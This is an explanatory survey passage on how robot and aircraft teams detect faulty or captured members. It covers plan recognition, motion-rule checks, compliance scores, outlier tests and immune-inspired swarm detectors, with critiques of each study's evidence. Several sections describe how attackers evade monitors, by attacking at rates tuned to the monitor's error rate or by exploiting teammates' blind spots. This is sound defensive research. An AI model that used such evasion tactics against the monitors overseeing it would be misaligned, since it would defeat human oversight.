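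This repair works only if B is right. Kaminka and Tambe (1998), in *What is Wrong With Us?*, assume during recovery that a sensor may miss something but will not report something that isn't there. If an enemy has faked a landmark for B, A will copy B's mistake. A and B may also swap plans if each adopts the other's at the same moment.

### Assuming agreement or disagreement

The scout's plan is harder to identify than B's because the scout flies forward under both plans. It flies in formation with the others on the route plan, and it looks for the enemy on the waiting plan. Another helicopter that sees it flying forward has to decide which plan it is following.

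Kaminka and Tambe rank the possible explanations by coherence:

coherence = number of members ÷ number of different plans among them

If all three helicopters are waiting, coherence is 3. If two are waiting and one is obeying a halt order, it is 1.5, and if each is on a different plan, it is 1. The software can choose the explanation with the highest coherence, which assumes as much agreement as the observations allow, or the one with the lowest, which assumes as much disagreement.

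Kaminka and Tambe tested both choices on every combination of helicopters that could miss the landmark. In the table, "caught" means the software correctly flagged a split in the team, and "quiet" means it correctly raised no alarm.

| Who missed the landmark | Has the team split? | A, assuming agreement | A, assuming disagreement | Scout, assuming agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | Quiet | False alarm | Quiet |
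| A | Yes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| B | Yes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A and B | Yes | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Scout | Yes | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A and scout | Yes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| B and scout | Yes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| All three | No | Quiet | False alarm | Quiet |

When A assumes agreement, it raises no false alarms but misses two of the six splits. In one of those two, A and B have both missed the landmark and are following the scout towards the enemy. All three are flying forward, so A's software infers that all three are still on the route.

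When A assumes disagreement, it catches all six splits but also raises an alarm in the other two cases, so the alarm alone doesn't show whether there is a split.

Kaminka and Tambe proved that these results hold in general for teams whose members all share the same team plans. If every member is following the same plan and the library includes it, full agreement is one of the possible explanations. Software that assumes agreement will then choose an explanation in which all members agree, even if it picks the wrong plan, so it never raises a false alarm. By the same reasoning, software that assumes disagreement never misses a real disagreement.

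They also proved that a lone observer can't get both guarantees from any fixed rule based on coherence alone. The scout looks the same to A on either plan, so A has the same list of explanations in both cases. A fixed rule will pick the same explanation each time, so it will be wrong in one case.

A can do better by checking both assumptions. The team is split if A finds a split even when assuming agreement, and together if A finds no split even when assuming disagreement. A needs to use the radio only when the two results conflict, which happened in four of the eight combinations.

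The bottom row of the table shows a limit of all these methods. If fog hides the landmark from all three helicopters, they fly on in agreement. A's alarm counts as false because the team has not split, even though the mission has gone wrong. A radio check would not help, since all three would give the same answer. The team still needs ordinary checks on the task itself, such as whether it should have reached the landmark by now.

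### Why watching a few members can be enough

In a centralised scheme one member watches the whole team, while in a distributed scheme the members watch one another and any of them can raise the alarm. The distributed scheme works better, as the last column of the table shows. The scout caught both splits that A missed, because it can easily tell whether an attack helicopter is flying, as it does on the route plan, or landing, as it does on the waiting plan.

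Kaminka and Tambe call a team member a *key agent* for two plans if it visibly behaves differently under each. They proved that a distributed team can always detect when members are following different plans, without false alarms, if every pair of team plans has at least one key agent and all members watch the key agents. This holds even though each member assumes that the team agrees on a plan.

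For the missed landmark, it is enough for B and the scout to watch A. If A alone has missed the landmark, the others see A flying when it should be on the ground. If only B or only the scout has missed it, that machine sees A land and can tell that the team has split. A doesn't need to watch anyone, provided that the others can tell it what they find.

The helicopters have two more team plans, one for halting on orders and one for joining the scout. The attack helicopters fly both on the route and when joining the scout, so only the scout's behaviour separates those two plans. The scout's behaviour also separates waiting from halting, because the attack helicopters land in both. Kaminka and Tambe count all three helicopters as key agents, but by their definition A and the scout are enough to cover every pair of plans.

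If everyone watches only A, and B alone misses the landmark, then only B, the faulty helicopter, can detect the split. B can do this if it has just failed to register a landmark, but not if its monitoring software has crashed. Watching more members than the proof requires would give the team some protection against such a crash.

Some teams have two plans under which every member's behaviour looks the same. Kaminka and Tambe suggest that designers look for such pairs in advance and require a radio check whenever the team might confuse the two. Designers could also make the plans look different. On the moor, for example, an aircraft that leaves its strip to follow tyre tracks could first climb 50 metres.

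### What the experiments found

In the 1998 tests, only one helicopter at a time ran the monitoring software. Kaminka and Tambe tried every combination of helicopters missing the landmark, first with an attack helicopter as the monitor and then with the scout, which gave 14 cases with at least one failure. The software detected a problem in 11 cases and correctly explained it in nine, and the team recovered in all nine. In two of the three undetected cases, all three helicopters had missed the landmark. When at least one had seen it, the scout and one attack helicopter monitoring together could detect and explain every failure.

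The 1998 results do not match the table exactly. In the earlier tests, the attack helicopter detected the split when only the scout had missed the landmark, but in the later tests it did not. The two studies used different plan recognition software, which may explain the difference.

Simply copying a teammate would have done much worse. Copying B would have led A to land correctly in two of the cases but to repeat B's mistake in two others. The scout had no teammate with the same role to copy.

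The software also detected every split in a second set of tests, in which one or both attack helicopters missed the radio message to join the scout. But it did not always explain the splits correctly. When neither helicopter received the message, the scout saw both stay put and found two equally coherent explanations. It picked one at random and wrongly concluded that headquarters had ordered them to halt.

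These tests cover a few plans and three simulated helicopters, and Kaminka and Tambe chose the failures themselves. The tests show that the method works on the problem that inspired it, but they don't measure its false alarm rate on real aircraft in wind and cloud.

Larger teams create two further problems. If each member's behaviour fits two plans, a team of 20 has more than a million possible combinations. Many members will also be out of one another's sight. Kaminka and Bowling (2001), in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents*, address the first problem with an algorithm called YOYO, which represents the combinations compactly instead of listing them. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of members, and it still raises no false alarms about disagreements. Kaminka and Bowling also reduced the number of members that a team has to watch. *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale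 Multi-Agent Teams*, by Kaminka, reports tests on monitoring problems with thousands of members.

### When members should differ

Sometimes the fault is that two teammates are doing the same thing. Kaminka and Tambe's helicopters attacked by rising from behind a hill, firing and dropping back, and some missions required that no two fire at once. The software can use the same comparison here but flag a match instead of a difference. This reverses the guarantees, so assuming agreement catches every clash but causes false alarms, while assuming disagreement avoids false alarms but can miss clashes.

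The search of the moor needs both kinds of check because all five aircraft should follow the same search plan, but no two should search the same strip. If aircraft 4 drifts into aircraft 5's strip, all five are still following the same plan, so only the check for clashes will detect the problem. Kaminka and Tambe could not extend their proof about key agents to such clashes, so a team can't assume that watching a few members will be enough to detect them.

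### Looking or asking

A member can also find out a teammate's plan by asking. Kaminka and Tambe give a rule for choosing between the two methods. A member should rely on observation when:

cost of observing + (chance of misreading × cost of a mistake) < cost of asking + (chance of a bad message × cost of a mistake)

Suppose a machine can observe its teammate, which carries a penalty of 1 and goes wrong 20% of the time, or ask by radio, which goes wrong 5% of the time. If a mistake carries a penalty of 20, observing has an expected penalty of 5 (1 + 0.2 × 20). Near the enemy, a transmission may give away the team's position and so carries a penalty of 10. Asking then has an expected penalty of 11, so observing is better. Over a quiet moor, a transmission carries a penalty of 1, so asking has an expected penalty of 2 and is better.

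Kaminka and Tambe measured how long groups of three players in simulated robot football took to agree on a new plan, with and without communication, in games lasting 6,000 time steps. The defenders of their 1997 team took 57.5 steps on average without communication and 6.8 with it. For the 1998 team, the averages were 13 and 4. Kaminka and Tambe think the newer players depended less on messages because they were better at monitoring the field themselves.

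They also suggest that the 1998 team could manage without communication, but the scores give weaker support for this. The team's average margin of defeat grew from 1.53 goals with communication to 2.13 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but communication may still have made a difference.

After a monitor flags something, it must also determine whether to alert the operator. In *Execution Monitoring in Agent Teams*, Berry, Wilkins and Lee (2003) estimated the value of each alert to avoid overloading the operator, and implemented this in teams of autonomous ground and air vehicles. The same approach could keep a monitor that assumes disagreement from reporting everything it flags.

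### Do the assumptions hold for learned controllers?

The helicopters followed plans that people had written and named. Many newer machines use learned controllers, often neural networks that turn sensor readings into actions without a list of named plans. Learned controllers undermine the guarantee against false alarms, because the proof requires the library to contain every plan a teammate might follow. If aircraft 4 has learned to follow tyre tracks and the library has no such plan, its teammates will either find no explanation for its behaviour or settle on a wrong one. Even a library that was complete when the mission began can become out of date if a teammate learns during the mission.

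Designers could keep the upper part of the tree by having people write a short list of team tasks and letting the learned controller decide only how to carry them out. Teammates could still compare tasks even if they could not predict each turn. But they would need to recognise each task from observed behaviour, and a learned controller might carry out two tasks in much the same way unless its training rewarded a visible difference.

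Hills, darkness and distance can hide a key agent from any controller, and Kaminka and Tambe acknowledge that their distributed scheme depends heavily on what members can see. Their method for explaining failures also works best when the observer recognises a new plan as soon as it begins.

The method also assumes that teammates are honest. Kaminka and Tambe limited comparisons to teammates partly because they expected outsiders to deceive the team. An enemy in control of B could land B whenever the others expected, and the comparison would detect nothing wrong.

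Learned controllers can take the place of a written library. A goal-conditioned controller takes a goal as an input, so an observer can use it to work out how likely the observed behaviour would be under each goal. Suppose aircraft 4 is equally likely to be searching its own strip or covering strip 5, and would turn east 20% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. One eastward turn raises the chance that it is covering strip 5 to 75%, and a second, independent eastward turn raises it to 90%. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) applies controllers of this kind to whole teams. The observer still needs a list of possible goals and a controller that behaves like its teammate's.

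### What recent work adds

Some recent methods model what a teammate is likely to know as well as what it is doing. In *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), robots that have lost contact estimate which of two tasks each teammate is heading for and consider what their teammates may believe about them. This could help when two robots must choose different tasks without communicating, since each needs to predict how the other will interpret its movements.

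*Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (2026) studies a problem even closer to that of the missed landmark. A robot that finds a task estimates whether and when a teammate found it too, and chooses an action to finish the task as quickly as possible. It assumes the teammate found the task as soon as, by its estimate, the task came within the teammate's sensing range. If the teammate started 1,500 metres from the task, flew straight towards it at 20 metres a second and could sense it from 500 metres, the robot would estimate that the teammate found it after 50 seconds.

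The time estimate assumes that a robot detects whatever comes within range. The helicopter that missed the landmark broke this assumption because it was within range but had a faulty sensor. The robot would therefore still need to check whether its teammate then behaved as if it had found the task.

Robots can also make a fault easier to recognise. In *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025), a robot that permanently loses communication gives up its target and circles the area where the interference occurs. In one experiment, a teammate saw the circling, estimated the position and size of the danger zone and passed the estimate to a third robot, and both avoided the zone. A monitor without this rule would have taken the circling robot to be abandoning its task.

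Language models might help explain failures that nobody listed in advance, but they are too slow to control fast movements. According to *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of cooperation between robots, most methods therefore use a language model only after a failure or conflict, while a faster system keeps the robots safe. One method in the survey, COHERENT, distinguishes between a wrong subtask, a task given to an unsuitable robot and an action the robot can't carry out.

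A language model may also recognise a problem but fail to deal with it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models as teammates in software tasks, without robots. On tests such as reporting misconduct, keeping a team on track and taking over a task, between 61% and 88% of failures came after the model had recognised the problem. On tests of sharing information and taking initiative, however, most failures came from not noticing it. The judges relied on what the models wrote, so they may have missed problems that a model recognised but did not mention.

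When Kaminka and Tambe's system detects a split, it automatically starts searching for the cause. Designers who give that job to a language model would need to test whether the model acts on what it finds.

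## How can teammates judge a member by watching how it moves?

Kaminka and Tambe's software had to work out which plan a teammate might be following before it could detect a problem. A team can instead check a teammate's motion directly. This suits teams whose members have no written plans to recognise, but it can misjudge a vehicle that has a good reason to move oddly.

Suppose aircraft 4 is flying north up its strip when its laser scanner detects a thin wire bracing a weather mast. It turns right, passes the wire and returns to its line. No other aircraft is close enough to detect the wire, so aircraft 5 observes only a sharp turn over what looks like empty moor. Aircraft 5's standard of correct motion determines whether it should treat the turn as aberrant. Designers may have specified that standard in advance, or the software may have learned it by observing what is normal.

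Aircraft 4 can also test itself, but Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) point out in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* that a robot with a failed power supply or computer usually can't report the failure. The simplest remedy is for every robot to send a regular signal that it is still working, so that silence indicates a fault. By 2017 this was one of the few methods that researchers had demonstrated on real swarm hardware, and they had tried it only on robots that had failed completely. Teammates need to watch a member more closely to detect a fault while it is still moving and transmitting.

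### Could anything unseen excuse the turn?

In *Distributed Motion Misbehavior Detection in Teams of Heterogeneous Aerial Robots*, Martini, Di Baccio and colleagues present a method for checking motion against written rules. They illustrate it with two aircraft flying at the same height and speed. Each flies straight until the other comes within a set distance, then moves a fixed distance to the left and flies parallel to its old path. It returns to the old path once the other aircraft is far enough away. An aircraft is therefore always in one of three modes (cruise, left or right), and only certain events can make it switch modes.

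An observer that knows these rules and can see everything near its teammate can predict the teammate's path and compare it with the measured path. Martini and colleagues compare the two using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other. If this distance is larger than a tolerance based on sensor quality, the teammate has broken the rules.

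An observer usually can't see everything around a teammate, though. Martini and colleagues divide the space around the observed aircraft into eight sectors, each in front or behind, left or right, and near or far. An observer close behind and to the right can't see the two sectors in front and to the left. The monitoring software on each observer therefore predicts every path that the rules would allow, given what might be in the hidden sectors. It flags the teammate only if the measured path isn't close to any predicted path.

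Suppose the rule on the moor is to turn right by 30 degrees if anything is within 300 metres ahead. At 20 metres a second, the straight path and the turning path are up to 100 metres apart after ten seconds. Aircraft 5 can't see what is ahead of aircraft 4, so it keeps both paths as predictions. Aircraft 4 stays within ten metres of the turning path, so aircraft 5 raises no alarm. If aircraft 4 had turned left, aircraft 5 would have flagged it, because no obstacle would justify a left turn under this rule.

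Under this standard, teammates give an aircraft the benefit of the doubt when it may have a good reason they can't see. A captured aircraft can therefore turn right without being flagged whenever no teammate can see the space ahead of it.

### When sharing views makes things worse

Martini and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by having the observers share what they can see. Each observer keeps a list with one entry per sector, which is 1 if the sector contains another aircraft and 0 if it doesn't. The observers then update their lists in rounds:

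- An observer that can see a sector keeps its own entry.
- An observer that can't see the sector enters 1 if any neighbour in radio contact has a 1, and 0 otherwise.

A correct entry moves at least one radio link further in each round. Four observers linked in a chain therefore need at most three rounds to agree. They then all make the same prediction and reach the same verdict. Martini and colleagues prove this, provided that the radio links connect all the observers, directly or through others, and each sector is visible to at least one observer.

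The second condition fails for the wire on the moor. An observer that can't see a sector has to start with 0, the lower of the two possible values. If nobody can see the sector, every entry remains 0 and the team agrees that the space is empty. The team then predicts that aircraft 4 will fly straight on, and flags it when it turns. The same happens if aircraft 3 has a clear view of the sector but its camera is too coarse to show the wire. On its own, aircraft 5 would have allowed for something it couldn't see and not flagged aircraft 4, but after sharing views it raises a false alarm.

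A third value for "unknown" would help in the first case, because the observers could keep allowing for an obstacle in any sector nobody had seen. The coarse camera would still be a problem, because aircraft 3 cannot detect that it missed something.

Another remedy is to let aircraft 4 report the wire. Martini and colleagues already assume that a misbehaving aircraft still sends correct information, which they say secure computing hardware could guarantee. Such hardware might stop an intruder from altering messages, but it can't correct a faulty laser that detects wires where there are none.

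### A trial with two real aircraft

Martini and colleagues tested the method in a European project on highly automated airfields, with two real aircraft and two simulated ones. The real aircraft were small enough to launch by hand, with maximum take-off weights of 5.5 and 3 kilograms. All four had the same two permitted manoeuvres: accelerating to full speed, and turning right by a set angle if a collision was possible.

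The heavier real aircraft, the Locomove, should have turned right to avoid one of the simulated aircraft, but it accelerated and kept going. The other three aircraft all detected that its path did not match the rules, and the second real aircraft raised the alarm. Simulating the aircraft in the Locomove's way avoided the risk of a real collision between them.

The trial shows that the method can run on real aircraft in flight, but it tested only an easy case. The Locomove failed to turn when its teammates knew that something was in its way, so they did not have to consider an unseen reason for its behaviour. An unnecessary turn is much harder to judge, because the observers have to establish that nothing was there. Martini and colleagues give no rates of false alarms or missed detections. They count wind among the causes of misbehaviour, so a healthy aircraft blown off its path would get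 the same label as a captured one.

The method also requires every member to know the rules that every other member follows. Martini and colleagues say detection would be very difficult without this knowledge. The requirement would be hard to meet in a mixed fleet like the one the Pentagon wants for Swarm Forge, because several companies would have to publish precise rules of motion and keep them up to date.

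### Seven rules and a score

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection of Malicious Unmanned Air Vehicles Using Behavior Rule Specifications*, Mitchell and Chen derive broader rules from seven things an attacker might do with a captured military aircraft. The aircraft must keep its weapons safe outside the battle area, report accurate data and give true assessments of its teammates. It must keep its landing gear up when away from its home base and send data only to approved recipients. It must leave its countermeasures, such as flares, off unless there is a threat, and use no more thrust than it needs while circling. Another aircraft or a control station monitors whether it follows these rules.

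Mitchell and Chen turn the rules into a list of every state the aircraft can be in, and mark each state as safe or unsafe. A full description, with every degree of latitude and every metre of height, would produce about 10²⁸ states, so they keep only the distinctions the rules need. For example, position has three values: home base, friendly air corridor and battle area. This leaves 4,608 states, of which 165 are safe.

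The rules permit 165 combinations of values for a safe aircraft. It must report accurate data, give true assessments and send data only to approved recipients, so each of these has one permitted value. Position, weapons and landing gear have five permitted combinations, because the weapons can be ready only in the battle area and the gear can be down only at the home base. Threat and countermeasures have three, because countermeasures can't be active without a threat. Flight status and thrust have 11 of a possible 12, because the aircraft can't circle with extra thrust. Multiplying 5 by 3 by 11 gives 165.

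The monitor then computes a score:

compliance = time spent in safe states ÷ total time observed

An aircraft that spends 30 seconds of a ten-minute period in unsafe states scores 0.95. The monitor classifies an aircraft as malicious if its score is at or below a chosen threshold.

Mitchell and Chen consider three types of attacker. A reckless attacker breaks the rules all the time. A random attacker breaks them only some of the time, to avoid detection. An opportunistic attacker adjusts to how often the monitor makes mistakes, for instance because of radio noise:

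chance of attacking = *C* × (monitor's error rate)^ε

Here *C* sets the general level of aggression, and a smaller ε makes the attacker attack more often. With *C* at 10 and an error rate of 1%, it attacks 10% of the time when ε is 1 and about 25% of the time when ε is 0.8.

The table gives the results for a threshold of 0.9 and a monitor that misreads the aircraft's state 1% of the time. The false alarm rate is 2.3% throughout, because it depends only on healthy aircraft.

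| Attacker | Share of time spent attacking | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 100% | Under 0.001% |
| Random | 80% | 0.005% |
| Random | 40% | 8.0% |
| Random | 20% | 23.3% |
| Random | 10% | 35.5% |
| Opportunistic, bolder | 25% | 18.5% |
| Opportunistic, bold | 16% | 27.9% |
| Opportunistic, cautious | 10% | 35.5% |

A team can raise the threshold to catch more of the patient attackers, but this also causes more false alarms. Mitchell and Chen raise it to 0.9993 to miss only 1% of random attackers that attack 20% of the time, and they report that false alarms then rise to 7.1%. If the monitor's error rate is 5% instead of 1%, meeting the same target produces 30% false alarms. At this higher error rate, the opportunistic attacker with ε at 0.8 becomes easier to catch, with only 3.3% false alarms, because by the formula it now attacks about 91% of the time.

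### How far to trust the error rates

All of these figures come from a computer simulation that moves at random between safe and unsafe states and does not model flight. For each type of attacker, Mitchell and Chen ran it 1,000 times, fitted a standard curve to the scores, and read the error rates off the curve.

The curve has a large effect on the results. An aircraft that attacks 20% of the time, watched by a monitor that errs 1% of the time, should score about 0.794 on average (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01). Putting that average into the formula for the curve reproduces the published miss rate of about 23%, and the same calculation works for the other random attackers. This suggests that the simulated scores hardly varied from run to run. But if they were all close to 0.794, a threshold of 0.9 would have caught all of these attackers. The 23% therefore appears to come from the spread of the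 assumed curve rather than from the aircraft's behavior.

The same problem makes the high threshold look much better than it is. A healthy aircraft scores 0.99 on average, because the monitor misreads it 1% of the time. If its scores stay close to 0.99, a threshold of 0.9993 would flag it almost every time, rather than 7.1% of the time. The real error rates depend on how much scores vary between flights, which Mitchell and Chen did not measure.

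Mitchell and Chen's comparison with another detector is also weak. They found no other detector for unmanned aircraft, so they chose one meant for industrial control systems, which its designers had tested on a standard set of network data from 1999. Mitchell and Chen's detector did better in most conditions, but the two were tested on different problems.

Such a score could be applied to the wire on the moor, where aircraft 4 reports an obstacle and aircraft 5 detects none. Under the rule on accurate data, a reading that differs too much from the monitor's own counts as a breach. This assumes that both aircraft are measuring the same thing. If the disagreement lasts 20 seconds in a ten-minute period, aircraft 4 scores 0.967 and passes a threshold of 0.9. A threshold of 0.9993 would allow only about 0.4 seconds in unsafe states, so the monitor would flag aircraft 4.

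The lower threshold seems sensible here because it doesn't flag a member for a brief act that nobody can explain. However, it also wouldn't flag a member for sending the team's search data to an enemy for 20 seconds. Mitchell and Chen rank their rules by importance, but the ranking affects only the order in which the monitor checks them. Every unsafe second lowers the score by the same amount. A designer could fix this by taking the most serious rules out of the average and raising an alarm at the first confirmed breach of any of them.

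Of the seven rules, only the one about thrust while circling comes close to checking how the aircraft flies. An aircraft with a weak motor could wander across the moor without breaking any of them.

### Comparing a vehicle with its neighbours

A team can compare a member's movement with that of its teammates, which are in the same water or wind. This avoids the difficult task of writing a rule for every way a vehicle can limp, drift or lag. Bolster and Marshall tried this with a simulated team of underwater vehicles in *Physical Behaviours for Trust Assessment in Autonomous Underwater MANETs*. (A MANET is a mobile ad hoc network, in which the vehicles pass messages to one another without fixed equipment.) Underwater messages travel as sound and are slow, rare and unreliable, so a team can't learn much about a member from its messages alone.

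Bolster and Marshall use three measures:

- Spacing is the vehicle's distance from the team's average position, divided by the average distance between members.
- Heading is the direction of the difference between the vehicle's velocity and the team's average velocity.
- Speed is simply how fast the vehicle is moving.

For each measure, the software calculates how far each vehicle is from the team's average at every moment, in standard deviations, and adds up the results over the mission. It then applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for one value that doesn't belong with the rest:

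Q = gap between the suspect value and its nearest neighbour ÷ gap between the highest and lowest values

Suppose six vehicles have totals of 10, 11, 11, 12, 13 and 30. The gap between 30 and 13 is 17, and the full range is 20, so Q is 0.85. For six values, the usual limit at 95% confidence is about 0.63, so the test flags the sixth vehicle.

The simulated team patrolled a harbour one kilometre square and 100 metres deep on one-hour missions. The vehicles moved between set points and also followed flocking rules, which kept them together, stopped them from colliding and lined up their headings. Bolster and Marshall ran 64 missions with a healthy team and 64 with each of two problems. In the first, an enemy had replaced a vehicle with a copy that didn't know the patrol route and tried to blend in by following the others. In the second, a vehicle had extra drag, as it might if its propeller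 were damaged.

| Measure | False alarms with a healthy team | Copy detected | Damaged vehicle detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Heading | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Speed | 3% | 94% | 37.5% |

Speed was the worst measure for detecting the slow vehicle, which surprised Bolster and Marshall. They think the collision-avoidance rules and the limits on how the vehicles could move hid the effect. In a flock, healthy members adjust to a slow one, so the fault also changes the standard the software uses to judge the slow member. The same could happen in any team whose members adapt to one another.

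Speed did help distinguish the two problems. The copy's speed deviated from the team's about 2.1 times as much as its teammates' did on average, while the damaged vehicle's deviated 1.5 times as much. Bolster and Marshall therefore set the dividing line at 1.75. The formula they print swaps the two labels, apparently by mistake. On a new set of simulated missions, the method correctly identified the copy in 91% of cases and the damaged vehicle in 94%, but it also flagged a member of a healthy team in 28% of missions.

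Bolster and Marshall call these results strongly positive, which seems generous. The test was meant to be wrong about 5% of the time, and a crew that had to investigate a healthy vehicle on more than one mission in four would soon stop paying attention. False alarms are this common partly because each of the three measures adds its own, and in the first set of missions their rates add up to about 22%. Also, neither problem did much harm, since the team passed its patrol points at rates within 2% of each other in all three conditions.

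The analysis also used the paths the simulator recorded, but a real team would depend largely on reported positions. The simulated network carried about ten messages a minute, so each of the six vehicles could report roughly every 36 seconds. At cruising speed, a vehicle would travel 54 metres between reports.

If one of these vehicles turned away from a fishing net that only its sonar could detect, its spacing and heading would both stand out. A one-minute detour would have little effect on totals for a whole hour, but it would take up a fifth of a five-minute window and might well trigger the alarm. The software cannot represent a reason for the turn, so a designer can adjust only the length of the window.

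### Gliders at sea

Researchers have tested learned standards at sea on underwater gliders, which sink and rise by changing their buoyancy and use their wings to turn that movement into forward motion. Missions can last months, and damage is common enough to be a concern. *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (2023) lists shark attacks, lost wings and sea creatures attached to the hull. Its method uses only simple data such as speed, heading and trajectory. On records from four real deployments with different problems, its results matched what the gliders' human pilots had concluded from reviewing the missions afterwards. The researchers then added the method to navigation software to warn pilots in real time.

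ALADDIN, a British project led from University College London with the National Oceanography Centre, came closer to routine use. According to the University of York's *Assuring Long-term Autonomy through Detection and Diagnosis of Irregularities in Normal operation*, experts have to pilot and monitor marine vehicles, which keeps costs high and limits how many can operate at once. The project built a detector that needs only data from normal operation, so nobody has to collect and label examples of every fault.

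The detector is a bidirectional generative adversarial network. In an ordinary generative adversarial network, one neural network generates imitation data while another learns to distinguish the imitations from real data. The bidirectional version also learns to compress real data into a short code from which the generator can rebuild them. After training on healthy dives, it should rebuild other healthy dives well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error is a sign that something has changed.

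The University of York's *2.2.4.1 Verification of sensing requirements* describes how the project tested the detector on a glider that spent 19 days at sea off Mallorca in July 2021. The National Oceanography Centre also put the project's tools into the system it uses to control its vehicles. Both are much stronger evidence of practical value than a simulation, although the project summary gives no false-alarm or missed-detection rates. The glider was also judged by a system for human operators, not by another glider, so the test does not show that teammates could do the same from a distance with less data.

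ALADDIN's tools are also meant to tell whether a problem comes from a fault in the vehicle, such as a control surface lost in a collision, or from a disturbance in its surroundings, such as a strong surface current. This resembles the problem of the wire on the moor, because a current affects one glider and can't be seen from shore.

The researchers needed labelled examples of faults for this job. The resulting models were accurate when the test vehicles operated much like those in the training data, but did not transfer well to other types of vehicle. They then built a separate model, MASNet, for vehicles that differ in design, region and task. A mixed team would have the same difficulty, because what aircraft 5 has learned about its own motors may not apply to a different make of aircraft.

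### Tolerating what is common

A glider's normal motion changes slowly, but a team may change its behaviour several times in an hour. If all five aircraft started circling because the operator had found something, a detector trained on straight flight would flag them all. Tarapore and colleagues drew on the immune system for a standard that could change with the team.

The body has effector cells, which attack, and regulatory cells, which restrain them. In the model that Tarapore and colleagues use, regulatory cells thrive on abundant material, such as the body's own tissue, so the body tolerates it. When material is rare, the effector cells prevail and the body attacks it. In a swarm, behaviour takes the place of the material. The software treats what many robots are doing as normal and flags what only a few are doing, so nobody has to define normal behaviour in advance.

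The robots first have to describe one another's behaviour. Tarapore and colleagues simulated 20 small wheeled robots with a top speed of five centimetres a second and noisy sensors that reached one metre. Each robot described a neighbour with six yes-or-no answers, which allowed 64 possible descriptions. Two answers concerned the neighbour's surroundings, such as whether it had had another robot within 15 centimetres for most of the previous ten seconds. Two concerned its movement, and a robot counted as moving if it covered more than 7.5 centimetres in ten seconds. The other two concerned how it responded to events.

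The robots exchange descriptions and settle differences by majority. Each then runs its own copy of the immune model and votes on whether its neighbours are normal. Once a robot has received more than five votes on a neighbour, the verdict is final for that ten-second period, after which the process starts again.

Tarapore and colleagues report that the system detected faults quickly with few false alarms, including when the robots combined several behaviours and when their surroundings changed. An earlier simulation study, *Abnormality Detection in Robots Exhibiting Composite Swarm Behaviours* (2015), found that the approach could also handle a new normal behaviour spreading gradually through a group. This matters because the first robot to adopt a new behaviour looks just like a faulty one.

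The 2017 simulation was more realistic than earlier versions of the method, which modeled robots as points with unlimited sensing. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019) then applied the method to physical robots. They noted that most research on faults in swarms had been done in simulation and dealt with a single type of fault or a specific task.

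This standard works badly for aircraft 4, whose behaviour is rare because it turns alone, for a reason its teammates can't detect. If half the team were turning away from wires, the same turn would pass as normal, but so would a random turn caused by a fault. The result depends on how many other aircraft are turning at the time, not on whether the wire is there.

The approach also needs a large enough team. In a team of five, only four members can vote on aircraft 4, so they could never reach the threshold of more than five votes. Designers could lower the threshold, but one aircraft is a fifth of the team, and it is hard to say what "rare" means in such a small group.

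### When every member is wearing out

Most of this research treats a fault as a sudden event that affects a few members while the rest stay healthy. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms*, argues that many real failures come from gradual wear, such as dust and debris building up on motors and sensors. All the robots wear out over the same period, but at different rates. The longer the worn ones stay in service, the less accurate the team's picture of normal behaviour becomes, and the harder it is to detect further wear.

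O'Keeffe's method also borrows from the immune system. Each robot stores short recordings of behaviour, such as 30 successive speed readings, which act as antibodies. It compares them with its own recent behaviour and that of its neighbours. Each recording has a number, like the size of an antibody population, that rises or falls with these matches. The robot counts as faulty when the number passes a threshold. The system can also keep recordings of known faults, as the body remembers past infections, which helps it identify whether the problem is in the motors or the sensors.

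Timing matters more with gradual wear than with sudden faults. A robot that goes for maintenance at the first sign of wear loses working time, while one that stays out too long may break down where nobody can reach it. On O'Keeffe's scale, where 1 is perfect condition, the best point to classify a robot as faulty was about 0.75.

He tested the method on up to 20 simulated robots that collected objects while their motors and sensors wore out. With the method running, the swarm averaged between 70% and 97% of its performance in perfect conditions. In most of the cases tested, the method also prevented robots from breaking down in the field. These are good results on a harder and more realistic problem than those in earlier studies, but the robots were only simulated and moved at no more than 22 centimetres a second.

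### Written rules or learned habits?

Written rules work better than standards learned from the group when several members go wrong together. If a bad software update sends all five aircraft out of the search area, a boundary rule catches every one. O'Keeffe acknowledges that learned standards can't easily detect faults that affect most of the group. Rules also produce more useful alarms, because an operator who sees "aircraft 4 left the search area" knows what to check, which isn't clear from "aircraft 4 is unusual."

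Learned standards are better at detecting problems that nobody thought to write down. For example, a glider bitten by a shark moves differently from a healthy one, so a learned standard can detect the problem even though no designer would have written a rule for it. Learned standards can also change with the team. Tarapore and colleagues point out that methods based on a fixed model need detailed knowledge of correct behaviour before the mission, so they don't suit robots that adapt.

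O'Keeffe suggests combining written rules with a learned standard, as the body combines inborn defences with acquired ones. On the moor, a few written rules could cover height, boundaries and minimum separation, and the learned standard could cover everything else. A breach of a written rule would justify a quick response, while unusual motion would justify only a closer look. This division seems right because it gives more weight to the written rules, where mistakes are easier to trace.

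Neither standard would catch aircraft 2, which flies perfect lines with a dead camera. Tarapore and colleagues describe an earlier method that could catch it, because robots compare how well they are doing the task instead of how they move. The method works when robots can measure their success often, such as when gathering objects. But five aircraft looking for one missing vehicle will nearly all report finding nothing, whether or not their cameras work, so comparing their results would reveal little.

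A single turn is not enough to settle the case of the wire under either standard. A team could learn more by recording where its unexplained turns happen. If aircraft 3 has the same laser as aircraft 4, for example, the team could swap their strips. If aircraft 3 then turns at the mast too, aircraft 4 was probably right about the wire. If aircraft 3 flies straight past the mast at the same height and aircraft 4 makes another sharp turn two kilometres to the west, a fault in aircraft 4's laser is the more likely cause.

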